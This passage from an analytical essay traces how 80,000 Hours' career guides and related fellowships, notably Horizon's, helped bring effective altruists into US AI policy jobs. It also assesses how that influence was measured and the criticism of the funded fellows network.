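There is little conflict at the very top. In a 2018 survey of international relations scholars, 61% put Georgetown among the five best master's programmes, ahead of Harvard at 49%. The choice is harder between universities such as George Washington and Columbia.

As evidence that a school's location matters, 80,000 Hours points out that four of the five schools most common among White House staffers in 2011 were in Washington. But Washington schools are large. Georgetown's security studies course takes 200–300 students a year and the main course at Johns Hopkins about 345, compared with about 35 at Yale and 30 at Stanford. Washington schools also attract people who already want to work in government. So their high count of alumni in the White House doesn't show that studying there improves a given student's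 chances of getting a job in government.

The value of prestige also varies with the president. According to 80,000 Hours, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staffers had Ivy League degrees under Joe Biden, but only 21% did in Donald Trump's first term. The case for studying in Washington seems strongest for people who will work there while they study. 80,000 Hours accepts that someone who already has experience and contacts in the city has less to gain.

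The guides also differ on technical degrees. The AI article lists a master's in machine learning among its main suggestions, and Mann and Batty thought a science or technology PhD could be a good choice. The master's guide advises against getting any technical degree just to enter policy, since such courses take a lot of time and teach little about government. That advice needn't deter people who already have a technical degree.

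### A computer science graduate in 2021

Suppose an American finished a computer science degree in summer 2021, wanted to work on AI policy, and could choose between a job in a congressional office, a master's and a fellowship.

Fellowships rank highest of the three, but most of the famous ones were out of the graduate's reach. The Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) programme, which placed people in federal agencies to train them as future leaders, required an advanced degree. The AAAS science and technology fellowship required a PhD, or a master's in engineering plus work experience. 80,000 Hours describes TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, as a fellowship for mid-career professionals, but also lists it among options for recent graduates. That left a few smaller schemes, such as the Scoville Peace Fellowship, which the graduate should have applied to but could hardly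 have relied on.

The guides differ on whether the graduate should start with Congress or a master's. Mann and Batty thought a place at one of the best policy schools was probably worth more than most entry-level jobs in Congress, so they would have recommended Georgetown if it made the graduate an offer. Under the later master's guide, the graduate should work in Congress first and start the degree in about 2023. Working first seems better for someone of 22 who has never worked in policy, because a year of answering constituents' letters is a much cheaper way to test whether the field suits them than a master's. Either way, a policy course would add more than machine learning, which the graduate had already partly studied.

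Evening classes are hard to combine with twelve-hour days in Congress. A job at an agency or think tank would fit better around the degree. But if all went well, the graduate would have finished in mid-2025 with two years in Congress and a respected master's. They would also have qualified for the PMF programme, although it was closing by then.

### How the advice has aged

President Trump's executive order of 19 February, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to promptly end the PMF programme, which President Carter had created in 1977. Experts quoted in Government Executive's *‘Salting the earth’* (2025) saw the order as an attempt to make the federal bureaucracy impossible to rebuild. OPM's *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025), a final rule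 published on 11 August, withdrew the programme's regulations. OPM also cut the fellowship from two years to one so that current fellows could move out of it.

80,000 Hours still gives outdated advice. It recommends that people with a new graduate degree take a PMF place over most jobs in Congress, and it names the programme first among its recommended fellowships. *AI policy in the US government*, a page recent enough to refer to the coming midterm elections, mentions the programme as a way into the White House. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours was still sending newsletter readers to the congressional review, though it also pointed them to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a separate website with more than 100 guides.

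80,000 Hours still tells beginners to put career capital first in its November 2025 article, *The US AI policy landscape*. The article gives more attention than the earlier guides did to "policy windows", the short periods when a crisis or discovery makes new laws possible. It puts the White House first among the places to work, since the president can act within hours, and adds state governments, especially California's, to the list.

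The biggest change is in the advice for readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years. They should favour shorter or part-time master's courses over law school or a PhD, and consider fellowships and jobs in Congress, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. In 2018, Congress was mainly a place to prepare for the executive branch, but for these readers it may now offer the best chance of having any influence before the decisions are made. 80,000 Hours still thinks some investment in career capital is often worthwhile unless a reader is highly confident that artificial general intelligence is fairly likely by 2027.

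Other kinds of fellowship also survive. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) covers a federal technology fellowship that might well suit a computer science graduate. At the graduation ceremony, the head of the Office of Personnel Management said the government had "starved for talent".

Career posts have become less secure, however. In *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (July 2026), Wagner reported that a recent executive order had moved about 8,000 career jobs into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes people much easier to dismiss. The administration had published so little about the order that its full scope was unclear. 80,000 Hours had presented the civil service as the stable alternative to a political appointment, but the difference in job security is now much smaller for people in the reclassified jobs.

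## What part did the guides play in bringing longtermists into US policy?

80,000 Hours didn't expect an article to change many careers on its own, because it had found that its most promising readers almost always needed some personal contact before they made a big change. Its annual review for 2018 described a process in which the website told people about the priority paths, and staff then advised the best-suited readers, introduced them to people in the field and helped them find particular jobs. Bowerman's article was therefore part of the first step.

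### From the article to an introduction

When 80,000 Hours announced the article in January 2019, it said it had hired Bowerman as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers, and it invited interested US citizens to contact him. His time was limited, because 80,000 Hours had two advisers, Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson, and more than 1,000 people were waiting for advice in December 2018. It had advised 217 people that year, on all kinds of careers.

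Advisers could introduce people to contacts and jobs, which an article can't do. In 2020, 80,000 Hours analysed recent cases and concluded that these introductions were the most valuable part of its advice, ahead of encouragement and basic checks on a person's plans. The analysis comes from the full version of a review that Todd (2021), then head of 80,000 Hours, summarised in *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*.

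Readers could also look for work on the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours named early successes at DeepMind, Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy, none of which is a US government office. Between 2020 and 2021, according to 80,000 Hours, advising calls rose from 284 to 831 and vacancies on the board from 1,820 to 3,212. But these totals cover every cause 80,000 Hours recommends, and it hasn't published a separate figure for US policy. By then it had put Bowerman in charge of all its one-on-one work, not just policy.

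### Who supplied the training, money and jobs

Other organisations provided most of what came next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, opened in 2019, the year Bowerman's article came out. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before it opened and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). That made CSET an obvious place for people who wanted to work on AI policy outside government.

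CSET also led indirectly to a fellowship. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the think tank and recruit its staff, traced the idea for the fellowship to hiring at CSET, not to a career guide. He said many applicants knew a lot about the technology but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy, and he knew of few programmes that would train them.

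In summer 2021, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a series of online talks on US policy careers with members of the effective altruism community in Washington. 80,000 Hours was not among the named organisers. The announcement, preserved as The Nonlinear Library's *US Policy Careers Speaker Series* (2021), advertised more than a dozen speakers over at least five weekly sessions, on topics including Congress, the White House, think tanks and graduate school. The organisers didn't record the talks, so that speakers could be frank, but one Forum writer wrote them up in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* and a companion post of advice. The Stanford group ran a second series in 2022.

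Open Philanthropy then offered money and placements through its Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy took applications until 15 September 2021 and planned to place people in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks from early 2022. Applicants didn't need policy experience. For agencies and think tanks, it planned eight weeks of part-time training, about seven hours a week, and a weekend in Washington. Applicants then had two months to find a host, with introductions and interview coaching. Recent graduates could apply for junior places at think tanks. A computer science graduate in summer 2021 therefore had a very good option that the older fellowships didn't offer, if they heard about it in time.

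Zwetsloot ran the project while Open Philanthropy incubated it. In 2022, it became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the first group of fellows. In November 2023, Horizon launched the career advice website now called Emerging Tech Policy Careers.

Horizon has since grown. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, counted more than 50 fellows in policy jobs. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement, put the number at more than 80 since 2022, with another 35 to follow in 2026. By July 2026, Horizon reported a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni in a call for applicants, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It said that over 90% of alumni had moved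 into full-time jobs in policy and government. It now offers most fellows $130,000 a year, up from $105,000 in 2023.

These numbers are impressive for a young organisation, at about half the 200 entrants in 80,000 Hours' rough calculation for AI policy. But many of the fellows work on biotechnology, and Horizon says it doesn't select for longtermist views, so not all of them count as longtermists whom the pipeline brought to Washington. Under Open Philanthropy's original rules, applicants officially became fellows only after they had found a host, and those who didn't find one left the programme. If Horizon counts the same way, its placement rate is near 100% partly by definition. People who apply for a policy fellowship also already want a policy job, so many of the 90% might have found one without the fellowship. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with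 confidence, although every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

### How 80,000 Hours counted plan changes

80,000 Hours measured its impact in plan changes, which were moves into higher-impact careers that people made at least partly because of its help. In its 2018 review, it rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 according to how much extra good it expected its help to do. It considered how likely the person was to have made the change anyway and how much better the new career was than the old one. A successful move into AI policy usually scored at least 10 if 80,000 Hours had played an important part. A score of 100 meant a larger move, usually into a more senior job.

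By the end of 2018, before small deductions for cases it had downgraded, the totals were roughly these:

| Rating | Plan changes | Points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 | 31% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 16% |

About 1% of the cases supplied nearly half the points, so the total depended heavily on whether 80,000 Hours had judged 21 careers correctly.

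80,000 Hours didn't say how many of the cases involved US policy, but it described two people in AI policy. Cullen, a Harvard law student, had been choosing between corporate law, while giving much of the salary to charity, and legal work on prisons or the environment. In 2017, an 80,000 Hours adviser suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to people in the field. That led to an internship and a job offer at the Center for the Governance of AI, and Cullen intended to join OpenAI after graduating. Michael Page left a legal career after reading an 80,000 Hours article about shortages of talent, later advised OpenAI on policy and then became a research fellow at CSET. Page estimated that the move into this kind of work came two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours.

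Cullen's case is good evidence that advice and introductions can change a career, since both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought the move unlikely to have happened otherwise. Cullen and Page both changed direction before Bowerman's article came out, so their cases are not evidence of its effect. Neither of them was working in the US government, though Page's job at CSET was the closest to it.

The ratings were too generous. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people behind the highest-rated cases and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it much less credit than it had given itself. Cotra estimated that the 2018 review had overstated the impact of the recorded plan changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours reviewed its records, five cases it had rated 100 or higher failed its new standard.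 *Our mistakes* calls this the most important mistake 80,000 Hours discovered in 2019. The organisation had been particularly over-optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism, because the community often helps people change careers without 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours then investigated a small number of "top plan changes" in depth and counted a larger group using simple criteria. Its 2020 review recorded a net gain of 11 top plan changes and 188 of the simpler kind. For 2021 and 2022 it relied partly on a survey in which 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. According to a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of the two-year review by 80,000 Hours (2023), 266 of these people met the criteria, meaning that they had started a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000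 Hours. Staff thought 19 of the cases were especially impressive and another 69 moderately so.

If all 266 people were right at the 30% threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused only about 80 of the changes. The true number could be much higher, but we can't tell from the count alone. The 266 changes also covered every cause area, so some readers may have gone into US policy and others into animal welfare or laboratory research.

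### Why the counts can't isolate the article

A hypothetical student in an effective altruism group at an American university reads Bowerman's article in 2019. Bowerman talks to the student and introduces them to someone at CSET. An Open Philanthropy scholarship pays for a master's at Georgetown, and a fellowship leads to a job on a Senate committee. 80,000 Hours can count this as a plan change, and the fellowship programme can count it as a placement. Both counts are accurate, but adding them would count the student twice, and neither shows whether the student would have reached Washington without the article.

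Timing also makes the guides' influence harder to isolate. 80,000 Hours' marketing lead estimated that people took about two years on average between first hearing of the organisation and making an important career change. Someone who discovered it through Bowerman's article would typically have changed course around 2021, just as the Stanford talks and Open Philanthropy's fellowship appeared. 80,000 Hours thought it had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017. That suggests the article didn't cause a large immediate surge, but the total is too noisy to rule out a modest effect on US policy.

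The more detailed case studies don't solve the problem either. Brenton Mayer, who ran the evaluations until late 2022, said that they lag by years, take hundreds of hours and depend on judgement calls that vary from person to person. 80,000 Hours' staff conduct most of the interviews, so interviewees may be too polite to say that the advice made no difference.

People in the 2022 survey most often named the website as the part of 80,000 Hours that mattered most to their decision, which is some evidence of its influence. But more than a quarter of those who met the criteria mentioned the general career guide of 2017, and 80,000 Hours didn't report how many mentioned Bowerman's article. It seems likely that the article helped many people who were already interested in AI to see Washington as an option, and that very few got there without help from somebody else.

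### How courses and advisers used the guides

The article also reached people through other organisations' reading lists. AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, put Bowerman's article first on its list of resources on US policy careers, as general background, followed by the more practical 2021 Forum posts. The entry for policy master's degrees read only "Under construction", a gap that 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide could have filled. On 10 September 2025, the course team added a note at the top calling Emerging Tech Policy Careers "a better alternative".

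Other advisers had made the same choice. *Additional resources on US policy careers* (Masley, 2025) recommended Horizon's site first and 80,000 Hours' policy guides and job board second. Andy Masley directed the effective altruism group in Washington and often spoke to people looking for policy jobs, so his recommendation is a useful sign of what they needed. Horizon's site had guides to individual agencies, résumés and particular fellowships, which a general career organisation would struggle to keep up to date. 80,000 Hours now sends foreign nationals to Horizon's site to find out which policy jobs are open to them.

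### Criticism of the funded network

The pipeline's success attracted critics. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for companies working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

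Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Raji also thought licences would entrench big companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

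Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He denied any financial motive and argued that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies more than small ones. Moskovitz said any profits from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

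The claim about screening is only partly convincing for the first group of fellows. In 2021, Open Philanthropy said the programme was for people with an interest, experience or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Politico found similar language in a 2022 document, though the same document said that applicants didn't need to share any particular worldview. People can be interested in a subject without holding a particular belief about it, but the two often go together. Levine's claim is also hard to square with Open Philanthropy's 2021 page, which says "we" will support applicants in finding hosts and introduce them to hiring managers. Zwetsloot's team may have done this work, but if so, they did it under Open Philanthropy's name.

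The accusation that Open Philanthropy was trying to make money looks weak. A more serious worry is that a foundation with strong views about which AI risks matter was paying for staff who help to write AI laws. Politico showed that the fellows had access, but not that they had changed the law. Its headline claimed far more than that, but the article didn't identify any provision that a fellow had written.

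The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later raised similar questions about restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow had worked in favour of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks hosted another before introducing a bill to give American customers priority for such chips, but his office didn't say whether the fellow had contributed. Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. Of its congressional placements, nine were in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

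Neither news outlet mentioned 80,000 Hours, but Bowerman's warnings about honesty and the community's reputation had anticipated part of the problem. Those warnings were about how individuals should behave, while Stretton and Skaggs objected to who paid the fellows. A fellow could follow all of Bowerman's advice and still have a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours had been publicly calling for this recruitment since 2019, but that does little to inform voters who have never heard of the organization, so Skaggs's call for disclosure seems right whatever one thinks of the fellows' views.

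A donor, rather than an official, probably did the worst damage to the community's reputation. 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning to give. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors then charged Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours says it deeply regrets having featured him. A year after the collapse, Politico introduced effective altruism to its readers as the movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous.

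### 80,000 Hours under Bowerman

Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, after more than a year of interim leadership following the FTX collapse. In early 2025, the organisation announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence. It has since made AI jobs more prominent on its job board and spends somewhat less time looking for vacancies in global health, climate change and animal welfare.

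In early 2020, 80,000 Hours asked several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community how they thought it ranked different careers. They believed it valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, two to five times more highly than its staff really did. 80,000 Hours treated this as a mistake and published broader lists of problems and careers. Five years later, it had reversed course and adopted a focus on AI close to the one those members had wrongly attributed to it.

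80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of promising candidates, in January 2021 because advising seemed more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023 because it thought powerful AI might arrive soon, which made quick results more valuable, and because there were more jobs to fill in AI safety, policy and security. By mid-2025, it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which those searches had made some difference.
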